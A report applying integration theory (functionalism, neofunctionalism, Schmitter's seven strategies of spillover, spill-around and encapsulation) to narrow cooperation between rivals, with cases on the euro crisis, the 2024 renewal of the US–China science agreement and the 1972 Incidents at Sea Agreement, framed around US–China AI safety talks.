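# Spill-back, spill-around and encapsulation: what narrow technical cooperation between rivals turns into

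## Spillover and the expectation that technical cooperation grows

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, but they also talk to each other about AI safety, meaning how to prevent accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over such systems. These talks are narrow and technical. They might widen until the two governments agree on limits to each other's most powerful systems, continue for decades at about their present size, or lapse at the next quarrel.

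Political scientists have asked this kind of question since the 1940s about mail, railways, coal and farm prices. The branch of the field that deals with it, integration theory, studies how separate states come to accept a common authority without one conquering the rest. Its best-known idea is spillover, in which cooperation on one technical task creates pressure for cooperation on the next, and joint institutions gain power as they take on more work. Events in western Europe seemed to support this idea from the late 1950s to the mid-1960s.

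### From Mitrany to Haas

The older theory behind spillover is functionalism, which David Mitrany set out in a 1943 essay, *A Working Peace System*. He was writing during a world war and wanted a way to lasting peace. Haas, Hanreider and colleagues summarize his reasoning in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s. Mitrany held that poverty, disease and economic disorder are the basic causes of war, and that states deal with them badly because these problems cross borders. He therefore wanted governments to build an agency around each problem and base its structure on the task. He could point to the Universal Postal Union and similar nineteenth-century bodies, which had handled cross-border mail, telegraphs and transport for decades. Several of them survived both world wars.

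On this account, cooperation grows in stages. An agency that works becomes a model for agencies in other fields, and its experts start to look beyond their own country's interest. Neighbouring agencies begin to coordinate, then whole groups of agencies do, and then general planning bodies appear. The last stage is some overall political authority, though Mitrany left it vague and did not think it urgent.

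All of this depends on keeping technical matters apart from political ones, and critics attacked that assumption first. Inis Claude doubted that anyone could separate the two. Even if it were possible, he thought, states would put off welfare questions until they had settled their political quarrels, and functional cooperation would expand only until a crisis halted it. P. G. Bock, who wrote the encyclopedia's account of functionalism, conceded that every international activity has political implications, but argued that the separation depends on perception. An activity can run by its own rules as long as governments regard it as technical, or as unimportant to their main concerns. This claim is more modest than Mitrany's and easier to defend, but it means that the activity is protected only while governments continue to see it that way.

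Like Mitrany, Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, started from the practical task, but he gave a different account of how cooperation grows from there. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, then only a few years old. His theory became known as neofunctionalism, a name that Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, call partly a case of mistaken identity because the theory departs so far from Mitrany's. Mitrany expected the task to determine the organisation, whereas Haas attributed much of the growth in cooperation to people with something to gain: industrialists, trade unions, political parties and the staff of the joint institutions. Haas also looked to changes among elites rather than in popular support, and he had a region in mind, while Mitrany's agencies could cover any territory.

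Ernst Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" whose institutions have or demand jurisdiction over the existing states. The end result would be a new political community on top of the old ones. Leon Lindberg, the other main founder of the theory, gave a more careful definition in 1963. It includes shifts in expectations and activities, but leaves out loyalties and specifies no end point.

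In this account, firms, unions and ministries back a stronger joint body because it looks like the way to get what they already want. A steel firm wants cheaper coal, a union wants a say over wages, and a ministry wants a deal to last. Their support produces a central authority that few of them planned, and none of them has to want a united Europe. Haas did not think the mechanism was limited to Europe. According to Ruggie (2008), writing with three co-authors for the reissue of Haas's 1964 book *Beyond the nation state*, Haas's fullest statement of it deals with the International Labour Organization, a global body concerned with workers' rights.

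### Coal and steel, step by step

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing coal and steel under a common European authority. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, trace the plan to fears among Germany's neighbours that Germany would use its dominance in both goods to hold back their recovery or to rearm. Coal and steel were scarce, and the Allies were about to give up control of German industry. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany joined. Their treaty set up a High Authority, which could propose policy and fine firms; a Council of national ministers, whose assent the Authority needed; and a court.

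The textbook story begins with a common market in coal and steel. The six member states abolish tariffs and quotas on both goods, so a French machine-builder can in principle buy German steel on the same terms as a German one.

However, steel has to be transported, and if a national railway charges more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, the extra charge acts as a tariff. A common market in steel therefore works only if the states also deal jointly with freight rates, and the treaty required railways to publish their rates and to charge every steel firm the same, whatever its nationality. Freight rates are part of transport policy, which affects every other industry, so the pressure to act jointly spreads to other sectors. Haas called this the "expansive logic of sector integration".

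In his part of the encyclopedia entry by Haas and colleagues, Haas described how people then act on this pressure. Producers, dealers and unions in the merged industries form associations across borders, while their ties with old allies at home weaken, and they ask for the common rules to cover closely related industries. Political parties want control over the new technocrats. Civil servants who have committed their governments to a joint goal find that they need further joint measures to reach it. Eventually the existing institution cannot meet these demands, and governments write new treaties. In 1957 the six member states signed two in Rome, creating the European Economic Community, a common market for the whole economy, and Euratom, for atomic energy. Haas traced Euratom in part to the Coal and Steel Community's inability to resolve a major fuel crisis.

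Later writers separated the pressures that this account combines, and Niemann and Schmitter define them. Functional spillover is pressure from the tasks themselves, when one sector cannot work properly under joint rules while neighbouring sectors remain under national rules. Political spillover is pressure from national elites, in and out of government, who come to look for joint solutions to their problems and push for more of them. Cultivated spillover is pressure from the officials of the joint institutions, who broker package deals in which each government gives up something and gains something, and whose own mandate grows in the process.

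The Coal and Steel Community's record fits the textbook story rather badly. Alter and Steinberg point out that no tariffs or quotas were in force when the six opened the common market for coal in February 1953, so the vote to abolish them was mainly symbolic. The real barriers were subsidies, cheap state loans and cartels, and governments blocked most attempts to remove them. Rail rates continued to favour local producers. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke its pricing rules more often than they followed them.

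Transport is the standard example of functional spillover, yet governments rejected a proposal for a transport community. They agreed instead to a much broader economic community with weaker enforcement powers. The High Authority could fine firms for breaking the rules and withhold payments from states that did. Under the Treaty of Rome, the new European Commission could only bring a state before the court, which could then declare that the state had failed to meet an obligation. Cooperation on coal and steel may still have helped lead to the treaties of 1957 through the habits, contacts and people involved. But choosing the broader project after rejecting the more closely related one looks more like a political decision than a technical necessity.

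The episode also shows why "more cooperation" is too loose a phrase. If neighbours who share a lawnmower start sharing their ladders and a van as well, they widen the scope of the arrangement, the range of subjects they handle jointly. If they then let a committee fine anyone who brings the van back late, they raise the arrangement's level of authority, which is how far joint decisions bind the participants. Spillover in the full sense means scope and authority rise together. In 1957 the scope of European cooperation rose enormously, but its power to enforce the rules arguably fell.

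### Why the expectation broke down

In 1958 Haas treated spillover as more or less automatic, and he expected a political community in Europe before the Rome treaty's twelve-year transitional period ended. By the time he wrote for the encyclopedia, he was more cautious, writing that "there is nothing inevitable in it". Actors who find that cooperation has strengthened the centre in ways they never intended may like the result and ask for more, or they may conclude that their original aim was a mistake and back away from it. Haas saw little reason to think the second reaction was less likely.

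He also limited spillover to tasks that are specific, close to people's economic welfare, and impossible to finish without new powers. Uniform road signs are too trivial to spill over, and defence and armaments tend to spill over less than common markets do. The participants matter too, because organisations that group states of very different power, wealth and political institutions "rarely function harmoniously". These conditions fit six neighbouring, mostly prosperous democracies much better than two rival great powers.

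The remark about defence touches on a distinction central to the case made by Haas's critics. Low politics covers trade, farming, transport, health and most of the routine work of ministries. High politics covers security, foreign policy, sovereignty and national identity, the matters on which a government thinks the country's survival or character depends. A minister who loses an argument over freight rates can hope to make up for it on another issue next year, but few ministers think about the army that way. In 1954, when the Coal and Steel Community was already operating, France rejected treaties for a European Defence Community and a European Political Community.

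Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard turned the distinction into a general objection in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), which described two competing logics. He compared the logic of integration to a blender, into which each government puts an ingredient without knowing how the juice will taste. Governments accept some losses because they expect to gain overall. The logic of diversity applies when something vital is at stake. No number of gains on lesser matters can then make up for a loss, so governments prefer to rely on themselves even when cooperation might bring greater gains.

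A neofunctionalist could answer that by the time integration reaches vital matters, governments will be too closely tied together to resist. Hoffmann doubted that they would fail to notice this happening. They might give up sovereignty a piece at a time, but they would watch more closely as integration approached its core. His sharpest disagreement with Haas was over the effects of success. Haas expected success on one task to create demand for the next, while Hoffmann expected it to bring the participants sooner to the questions on which they disagreed. A common market could make the six members richer without settling what the wealth was for, and they had different ideas about the cold war, Britain and Europe's place in the world. He added that the method suits small states better than large ones, because welfare makes up more of a small state's politics and joint institutions protect it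 from its bigger neighbours.

Hoffmann had a recent example in the European Community's crisis of 1965. That spring, the European Commission proposed a package that tied money for the common farm policy, which France wanted, to an independent income for the Community and more budgetary power for its parliament, which President Charles de Gaulle did not want. The package was a nearly textbook case of cultivated spillover, in which joint officials build a deal that would enlarge the joint institutions. De Gaulle refused it, and from July French ministers stayed away from Council meetings in what became known as the "empty chair" crisis. France returned in January 1966, after a settlement in Luxembourg that in practice let a government hold up a majority vote by citing a very important national interest.

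The crisis damaged the theory, though it fits Hoffmann's division less neatly than people often suppose. It started over farm finance, which is low politics, and became a dispute about sovereignty once the Commission tied new powers to the funding. A less prominent case in 1959 also began with low politics, in this instance a coal surplus. Europe was producing far more coal than it could sell, and the High Authority asked the member states to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. Germany, France and Italy refused, and argued that national governments should decide how to respond. In both cases, governments resisted an increase in joint authority, whatever the subject.

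Neofunctionalists revised their theory to address its weaknesses. Lindberg added that spillover requires member states to have the will to proceed, and in 1968 Haas added the "dramatic political actor", a category that most obviously fit Charles de Gaulle. Niemann and Schmitter find these additions sensible but ad hoc, with too little connection to the rest of the theory.

Hoffmann wrote that half-way attempts at union "must either snowball or roll back", but after 1966 the Community did neither. It kept its Commission, court and farm policy, governments kept their vetoes, and its tasks and authority eventually grew again. Haas declared his theory obsolescent in the mid-1970s. His former student Philippe Schmitter had already begun in 1970 to name the outcomes that cooperation can have besides spillover.

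## Schmitter's seven strategies and the two scales behind them

Schmitter developed his alternatives to spillover from his work on Latin America, where he studied the Central American Common Market and the Latin American Free Trade Association in the 1960s. Neither was developing as the European Community had, and a theory that could only describe growth was of little use there. *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (Schmitter, 1970) therefore lists seven strategies, including spillover, that a government can adopt when it is disappointed with the results of cooperation.

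Each strategy combines a change in scope with a change in the level of authority. Scope and authority can each rise, fall or stay about the same, and they need not move together.

| | Scope falls (−) | Scope about the same (0) | Scope rises (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority rises (+)** | Retrench | Build-up | Spillover |
| **Authority about the same (0)** | *no name* | Encapsulation (inside the zone of indifference) | Spill-around |
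| **Authority falls (−)** | Spill-back | *no name* | Muddle-about |

An example helps to tell them apart. Suppose two countries share a river and have a commission that measures pollution in it and recommends limits.

| Strategy | Scope | Authority | What the participants do | What happens to the river commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | + | + | Take on new subjects and strengthen joint decisions | It adds flood control, and its limits become binding |
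| Spill-around | + | 0 | Take on new subjects only | It adds fisheries and shipping, but still only recommends |
| Build-up | 0 | + | Strengthen the joint body but keep it out of new subjects | It still deals only with pollution, but its limits become binding |
| Retrench | − | + | Strengthen joint decisions but drop some subjects | It stops covering farm runoff, while its limits on factory waste become binding |
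| Muddle-about | + | − | Let joint officials discuss more and decide less | Its staff discuss floods and fish too, but lose the right to issue recommendations |
| Spill-back | − | − | Retreat on both, perhaps to where things stood before cooperation | It shrinks to swapping data on one pollutant, or closes |
| Encapsulation | 0 | 0 | Meet a crisis with marginal changes | After a chemical spill it buys better sensors and carries on |

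Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, a seminar presentation, defines all seven strategies. Some of the definitions are less neutral than the signs. Under muddle-about, governments let joint officials "debate, suggest, and expostulate" while reducing their capacity to "allocate values", political scientists' term for deciding who gets what. Malamud (2005), in *Spillover in European and South American Integration*, defines six of the strategies in nearly the same way and adds that only spillover and build-up lead towards a political community, so extending cooperation to more subjects is not enough by itself.

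A zero in the tables means a change too small to leave what Schmitter called the zone of indifference, the range within which an arrangement stays essentially as it was. A new annual workshop or a renamed committee would normally fall inside this zone. Encapsulation stays inside it on both scales, spill-around leaves it only on scope, and build-up leaves it only on authority.

The width of the zone remains a matter of judgement, and Schmitter's attempts at measurement show why. To measure authority, he listed 44 yes-or-no characteristics of international institutions and asked colleagues who studied such institutions to apply them. The answers formed a reliable scale for ranking institutions against each other. But the grid requires following one arrangement through time, and the scale's steps were too large to show changes in a single organisation's authority.

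Scope looks easier to measure, because one can count subjects. Leon Lindberg proposed a checklist of 22 issue areas. Schmitter preferred the political scientist Joseph Nye's suggestion to list each country's ministries and agencies and rank them by their "political distance" from the subjects on which cooperation began. By that measure, a river commission that adds fisheries has expanded its scope much less than one that adds border policing, although both have added one subject.

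Schmitter named seven of the grid's nine cells. The two he left unnamed cover participants who drop subjects but leave the joint body's authority about the same, and participants who keep their subjects but reduce that authority. Neither combination is unusual, since a government that distrusts its partner, for example, may well want to remove the sensitive subjects and leave everything else alone.

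### Decision cycles

In Schmitter's model, governments usually reconsider an arrangement's scope and authority only when a crisis or disappointment forces them to. He called each round of this process a decision cycle. Participants agree on some objectives and set up a way to pursue them. The results then differ from what they expected, because of outside events or the cooperation itself. Each participant works out what it now wants, and they settle on a joint response, which becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

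*Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002), which reprints and revises much of the 1970 article, names four tensions that cooperation itself generates. Nobody can guarantee that the gains will be equal. Subjects that looked separate turn out to be connected. The participants cannot isolate their dealings from the world economy. And as contact increases and information improves, each becomes more sensitive to how well its partners are doing. This last tension complicates the expectation that openness builds trust, since better data on a joint project also makes it easier to see who is gaining more.

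Schmitter divided the cycles into three kinds. In initiating cycles, chance events and personalities matter a great deal, and he conceded that his model predicts these cycles very poorly. Priming cycles follow if joint decisions start to change the participants, as firms and officials organise around the common rules. In a transforming cycle, governments would have used up most of the gains from linking their economies and would start to combine their political systems. By 2002 he counted as many as five priming cycles in Europe and doubted that the European Union had reached a transforming one.

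Schmitter's own answer to whether cooperation will spill over was "it depends". He thought encapsulation was the most likely result of a cycle in general, and spillover the most likely once priming was under way, but he expected most arrangements never to get that far.

The cycle also distinguishes a stable arrangement from a defunct one. Schmitter counted an arrangement as encapsulated if its participants responded to a crisis by reaffirming what they were already doing, and as disintegrated if it no longer produced crises or responded to them. A committee that has met without incident for ten years may therefore be either, and an observer cannot tell which until a crisis comes.

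The seven names describe what individual participants want, but the joint outcome can be one that none of them wanted. Suppose the downstream country wants binding pollution limits and the upstream country wants to close the river commission. If neither can persuade the other, and neither cares enough to withdraw, the commission continues as before. The outcome is encapsulation, even though one government pursued build-up and the other spill-back.

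Increasing scope or authority is harder than reducing it, because an increase usually needs every member's consent, while a retreat may need only one government. Schmitter observed that spill-back typically begins when a single country defects and halts the whole process. A bilateral arrangement cannot survive the loss of a member, though a larger one may.

Schmitter treated each country as one participant in the early cycles and broke countries up into ministries, regions, classes and interest groups only in the transforming ones. Nye and Lindberg, who commented on his draft, both thought national unity breaks down sooner. Lindberg cited Haas's study of coal and steel as evidence that governments may have no single worked-out position even at the start. If they were right, a national strategy is itself a compromise, for instance between a science ministry that wants more joint projects and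 a security service that wants fewer.

### When disappointment leads to more cooperation

Schmitter's explanation of how participants choose a strategy starts with fairness. In what may be called his equity hypothesis, each participant compares its returns with what it expected and with what the others receive. A participant satisfied on both counts leaves the arrangement alone and eventually settles for encapsulation, unless a less satisfied partner reopens the matter. A mildly dissatisfied participant asks for more cooperation, either on new subjects in which it might do better or through a joint body with enough authority to redistribute the gains. A badly dissatisfied participant tries to cut scope, authority or both.

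To illustrate the turn with invented numbers, suppose both river countries expect to gain 10 a year. Each measures its dissatisfaction by how far it falls short of 10 or of the other country's gain, whichever gap is larger. A country tolerates a gap of up to 2, asks for more when the gap is between 2 and 6, and retreats when it is above 6.

In the first year the upstream country gains 10 and the downstream country gains 9. Downstream had hoped for 10, so it is 1 short of its hopes and 1 behind upstream. Both gaps are small, and downstream does nothing. In the second year upstream gains 14 and downstream gains 10. Downstream now has what it hoped for, but it trails upstream by 4 and asks for something more, perhaps a joint fund to share the savings from cleaner water. Upstream is content and sees no reason to agree. In the third year upstream again gains 14, but downstream gains only 6. The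 larger gap, between the two countries' gains, is now 8, and downstream looks for a way out.

On this hypothesis, moderate failure makes cooperation grow, while complete satisfaction or serious unfairness stops its growth. This differs considerably from the early account of spillover, in which success on one task creates demand for the next. The hypothesis also explains how cooperation can come under strain in a year when everyone gains.

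The weak point in Schmitter's account is that it gives no way to tell in advance when dissatisfaction will stop having a positive effect. He wrote only that the effect is positive within "a certain negative range". An observer can therefore explain a demand for more cooperation and a walkout equally well after the event. Schmitter also suspected that the influences on a participant sometimes multiply rather than add up, so that an unequal distribution of gains becomes much more dangerous when few groups across the border have a stake in continuing.

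The range is probably narrow between rivals. Schmitter argued that members of the European Union trust one another not to use force and so worry less about who gains more. Two powers whose armed forces prepare for a possible war with each other lack that reassurance. A gap in gains that a Dutch minister would try to fix with a bigger common budget might be enough to make an American or Chinese minister pull out.

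### How the words changed

Schmitter later wrote that his 1970 article "passed virtually ignored". When he returned to it in 2002, he kept the two scales but gave some of the strategy names new meanings, and both versions appear in the literature.

Spill-around originally meant covering more subjects at the same level of authority. The 2002 definition is the multiplication of specialised, independent organisations that governments fully control. A river commission that takes on five more subjects but still only makes recommendations fits the original definition. The newer one suggests five separate councils, one each for fish, floods, shipping, dams and tourism. Under both definitions, cooperation is broad but has little binding power.

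The meaning of muddle-about changed more. In 1970 it meant wider discussion with a loss of authority. In the 2002 essay it means trying to survive a crisis without changing the institutions, and Niemann and Schmitter define it similarly in 2009. This newer meaning is very close to encapsulation. The remaining difference seems to be that muddle-about is what governments attempt in a particular crisis, while encapsulation is the stable condition an arrangement reaches if it keeps responding that way. Nobody could tell them apart after a single crisis. Malamud, writing between 2002 and 2009, still used the 1970 meaning and treated muddle-about as the opposite of retrench.

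The other terms changed less. Build-up kept its meaning, while spill-back came to mean withdrawal from earlier commitments, with no explicit requirement that both scope and authority fall. Niemann and Schmitter's list omits retrench.

From here on, this report uses all seven terms in their 1970 meanings, with the signs given in the table. Those definitions distinguish muddle-about from encapsulation, and an observer applying them must say what happened to authority as well as to the list of subjects.

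### Using the grid on the euro crisis

*Neofunctionalism revisited* (Nicoli, 2019) makes the most careful use of the scheme. It covers the crisis that began around 2010, when several eurozone governments could no longer borrow on affordable terms. The European Union and its members responded with a series of new funds, rules and procedures up to 2016, and Nicoli placed each one on the grid.

Nicoli's scope axis shows whether new functions came under European decision-making or returned to national governments. The other axis shows who decides. He coded a measure as strong spillover if it gave power to the European Commission alone, and as spillover closer to the centre of the grid if the Council of national ministers and the European Parliament decided together. If the Council alone decided by majority vote, he called the measure a weak spill-around. If the decision required the consensus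 of governments or the approval of national parliaments, he called it a clear spill-around.

He placed the measures twice, once from the legal texts and once from an October 2018 survey of about 100 academics, policymakers and think-tank staff, many of whom had helped set the measures up. The article refers to 13 measures in one place and up to 15 in another. In its conclusion, he sorts them into 11 entries, one of which combines a rescue fund with its predecessor.

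| Nicoli's coding | Entries | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 4 | Joint supervision of large banks; a joint authority for winding up failing banks; a European investment fund; the European Central Bank's wider reading of its mandate |
| Strong spill-around | 2 | The permanent rescue fund for governments, with its predecessor; the 2012 treaty on budget discipline |
| Weak spill-around | 3 | The first, smaller rescue fund; the yearly review of national economic policies; the procedure against economic imbalances |
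| Law and experts disagree | 2 | The 2011 reform of the limits on deficits and debt; the 2015 clause that made those limits more flexible |

The same crisis thus changed cooperation in different ways. The permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, can lend to a government only if all participating states agree, and some national parliaments must also approve. Experts rated the fund a major step in integration, at 4.4 on a scale that ran to 6, but gave it only 1.6 out of 5 on the governance scale, where low scores mean that governments are in control. Bank supervision scored 4.7 and 3.3 on the same scales. National supervisors had previously tried to coordinate with each other, but governments gave the decisions to the European Central Bank.

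Nicoli's explanation for the difference is plausible. Rescue loans put taxpayers' money at risk, which makes them high politics, and the countries that would have to provide most of the money were not the ones in the worst trouble. They agreed to a new fund but kept a veto over it. With bank supervision, governments had a reason to hand the job to someone else, because a national supervisor may go easy on its own banks and leave neighbouring countries to suffer the consequences. Of the surveyed experts, 89% agreed that other parts of the reform would have been far more ambitious if Europeans had had a stronger common identity.

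The European Central Bank's case is unusual because no government meeting produced it. In July 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank then interpreted its duty to keep prices stable as including a duty to preserve the currency. Experts gave this case the highest scores on both scales. A joint institution with enough independence can extend its own mandate this way, but countries without one can reach spillover only if their governments choose it.

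The two disputed entries show a difficulty that will come up in almost any case, which is that an observer who reads only the legal text will tend to see more authority than there is. Under the 2011 reform, a sanction that the Commission recommends against a government with an excessive deficit takes effect unless a majority of governments votes it down. On paper that is a large gain in authority. But the experts scored governance at 2.7, just on the governments' side of the middle. Nicoli suspects that they were thinking of practice, since the Commission negotiates at length with the government concerned before it starts a case.

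The two scales also measure different things. Schmitter's 1970 scale records whether authority rose or fell compared with before, whereas Nicoli's records what kind of authority the new measure has. Nicoli's spill-around therefore takes the place on the grid that Schmitter gave to muddle-about. This makes little difference for the rescue fund, because a new fund under government control adds a subject without taking power away from anyone. It matters for the imbalances procedure, which gave the Commission the right to monitor whole economies and propose sanctions, while ministers kept the final vote. Authority rose somewhat, so on the 1970 scale the procedure looks more like a modest spillover.

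None of the eleven entries is a retreat, but they are weak evidence of how often crises end in one. Nicoli examined the measures that the crisis produced, which leaves out proposals that governments turned down, and set encapsulation and retrench aside as not applicable. Nicoli also acknowledged that the theory still needs to cover episodes in which integration failed to take place.

### Authority where there is no joint institution

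Nicoli could compare the powers of a commission, a central bank and a council of ministers, but the United States and China have no joint body that can bind either of them. Authority between rivals has to lie in their commitments, and legal scholarship offers a way to describe how strong those commitments are.

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues break the legal strength of an international arrangement into three components. Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds the states. Precision means that the rule clearly defines what they must, may or may not do. Delegation means that they have given some authority to a third party. Each comes in degrees. For example, a consultative body in which governments bargain has little delegated authority. One that monitors, collects information or gives non-binding rulings has more, and a court or an agency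 with independent administrative powers has the most.

Two governments might promise to "work together on the safety of dams". This promise is vague, binds nobody and gives no outsider a role. A promise to warn each other within six hours of any crack longer than a metre would add a good deal of precision, but it could still be purely political. A treaty would add obligation, and giving an engineer from a neutral country the right to inspect the dams would add delegation.

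Obligation, precision and delegation should not be added into one score. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a law article that builds on the same framework, points out that precision may indicate both high legalization and low delegation. Detailed instructions leave an agent little to decide. The same problem arises when rivals write long, exact rules about what they will not share, because the text becomes more precise but joint decisions bind neither side any more than before. For the grid, a rise in obligation or delegation is therefore fairly good evidence that authority has risen, but precision counts only where it makes a commitment to the other side harder to evade.

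### The US–China Science and Technology Agreement

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed an agreement on scientific cooperation on 31 January 1979, during Deng's visit to the United States. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), it was one of the first agreements between the two governments after they established diplomatic relations. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* describes it as an umbrella agreement, which provides a framework for scientists from both countries to work together. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, lists its subjects as agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences, engineering, and educational exchange.

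By the time the agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, the United States had come to see China as a strategic competitor. American critics worried about Chinese industrial policy and the risks of doing research in China, and even supporters accepted that the text no longer matched American policy. The two governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, while they negotiated. It lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December they signed a protocol that amended it and renewed it for five years from the day it had lapsed.

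Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* reported that the new version is narrower. It covers only basic research and does not facilitate work on critical and emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and quantum computing. According to the State Department, cited in ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the agreement also keeps its intellectual property protections and adds guardrails for the safety and security of researchers.

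The agreement now covers fewer subjects on stricter terms, but retrench also requires authority to rise, and there is little sign of that. It was a commitment between two governments before December 2024 and still is, for another fixed term, so obligation has hardly changed. None of the reported changes gives a third party anything to decide. Precision has clearly increased, and some of the new provisions may bind each side more firmly in how it treats the other's researchers, but much of the added detail sets out what the agreement does not cover. Retrench would fit if the two governments had dropped AI and quantum computing and also created a panel to rule on disputes over shared data.

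Spill-back does not fit either, at least in its 1970 sense, because authority did not fall. The renewal belongs in one of the two cells Schmitter left unnamed, where scope shrinks and authority stays about the same. Encapsulation seems too generous a label, because the governments removed the subjects furthest from routine science by Nye's test of political distance, and they compete hardest over those same subjects. Someone who considers the lost subjects marginal could still place the renewal inside the zone of indifference and call it encapsulation, since ordinary scientific cooperation continues under the same framework after a crisis.

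The result also depends on when the case is coded. In October 2024 no agreement was in force, and anyone who coded the case that month would have recorded a complete spill-back to the situation before 1979. Two months later the governments closed the gap retroactively. Coding makes sense only once a decision cycle has ended, and this one ended almost sixteen months after the first expiry date.

The equity hypothesis partly explains how Washington approached the revision of its science agreement with China. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a specialist commentary, judges that over the years the agreement probably benefited China more than the United States. It adds that the United States now has more to gain, because China has become a leader in several fields. A government that believes it has received the smaller share might ask for more cooperation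 or for less, and Washington cut the scope while demanding better terms for what remained. But American officials also wanted to reduce risks to national security, and a government with that worry may refuse to share a technology even when the exchange would be equal. Schmitter built his hypothesis for partners who compare their benefits, and it explains little about partners who fear how the other will use those benefits.

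The present term runs until August 2029, when the two governments will have to decide again.

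## Encapsulation: cooperation that lasts and stays small

Schmitter expected governments to change an agreement as little as they can when it comes up for renewal or a crisis forces them to reconsider it. He called this the hypothesis of natural entropy because he thought international cooperation, somewhat like a physical system left to itself, tends to run down to a state of rest. On this view, encapsulation is the normal outcome and spillover is an exception that needs explaining.

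### The least change that will do

The hypothesis rests on two claims about what governments do after a disappointment. Schmitter first supposes that they share only a few aims and, despite the tensions between them, settle for whatever meets the minimum of those aims instead of looking for the best arrangement available. That is why the river commission responds to a chemical spill only by buying better sensors. A court that could fine polluters might serve both countries better, but they would first have to agree on its judges and powers, and the spill does not force them to.

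Once officials have a solution that works, they try to isolate the organisation from its surroundings as far as they can. They may limit who attends, keep other subjects off the agenda and send political complaints elsewhere. In time these habits become what Schmitter calls "a self-maintaining set of institutional norms", and officials follow the routine without reconsidering whether it is worthwhile. Cooperation then stays the same size until an outside shock or an unintended result of the cooperation disturbs it.

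The argument depends mainly on participants sealing off the organisation. In Haas's account, cooperation grew because one sector depended on the next, as steel did on rail freight. Participants who seal off an organisation refuse to extend cooperation to connected sectors. They can rarely seal it off completely, as Schmitter concedes in his list of tensions.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any growth to an exceptional disturbance. Schmitter replied that a theory of integration should specify the exceptions, and he named some, such as interest groups that organise across borders and joint officials who promote new policies before anyone asks for them. His evidence that encapsulation is the norm is an impression rather than a count. He wrote that the world has hundreds, if not thousands, of bodies that provide a service without expanding their tasks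 or changing the sovereignty of their members. His exception was the European Union, where a wider commitment had followed each long period of stasis.

Schmitter expected most organisations to stop growing long before they reach high politics. His model rests on the assumption that governments can separate a subject from others, manage it jointly and compromise over it, if necessary by offering each other concessions elsewhere. Two governments can split a budget or phase in a tariff, but they have much less room to bargain over who owns an island or which of them commands an army. He called such matters "indivisible".

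### Who keeps it small

In Schmitter's account, an arrangement starts to settle when its gains fall into a pattern each side can accept. The firms, ministries or scientists who use the organisation's service become content with what they get. They could ask for more, but a bigger organisation might serve them worse, and they grow wary of risking a modest benefit for a larger, less certain one. Haas had expected industrialists and unions to push cooperation forward, but in Schmitter's account the same kind of people can end up keeping it from expanding.

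People who work together also learn about their counterparts, but in a small organisation few people have the chance. Schmitter thought this effect would stay within "a small bureaucratic clique" devoted to its established procedures. A dozen officials may come to trust one another completely while their governments remain as suspicious as before. Outsiders adjust to the arrangement and come to see it as unobjectionable, which removes one threat to it and also one reason to strengthen it.

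An encapsulated organisation can still change later. Governments may choose build-up, which means giving it more authority over the same subjects. Schmitter thought they would find this most attractive where the organisation is already competent and developments in its one field affect the members strongly but unequally. For example, a river commission could stay small for decades and then gain real powers over pollution because a drought had made water scarce.

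### Dormancy, failure and insulation

An arrangement that stays small may be encapsulated, dormant or failed. A dormant one exists on paper but nobody uses it, which a crisis will usually reveal. A failed one no longer does its original job. Schmitter tied encapsulation to satisfactory performance, so a commission that has measured pollution for thirty years without taking on a second subject has not failed, as long as people still rely on its measurements.

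Insulation is harder to distinguish from encapsulation because it is often the cause. Governments insulate an arrangement when they give it its own channel of communication, keep its proceedings secret or forbid its officials to discuss anything else. Insulation is a design choice, while encapsulation is a result that shows only over several crises. Insulation need not lead to encapsulation, since the European Central Bank, though independent, widened its own mandate in 2012.

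Schmitter's theory may still apply to armed rivals. He excluded cases in which one member uses force to make the others comply with joint decisions. But he wrote in a note to his 1970 article that violence with no direct connection to the joint work does not disprove the theory and may not even make it irrelevant. He had in mind the "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, both members of the Central American Common Market.

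### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Through the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range. Ships bumped, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews rehearsed attacks on the other side. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed an agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

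The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other and of the other side's formations, and it bars crews from simulating attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge or performing aerobatics overhead. Each side gives a few days' notice of anything that would endanger ships or aircraft. A navy with a complaint takes it to the other side's naval attaché, and delegations meet once a year, alternately in Moscow and Washington, to go over what happened.

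Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American side at the first review, in Washington in May 1973. He told his delegation to take no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to admit that the Soviets might be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed a connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded it, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it, though he could not later explain why he said so. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Alekseyev went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty.

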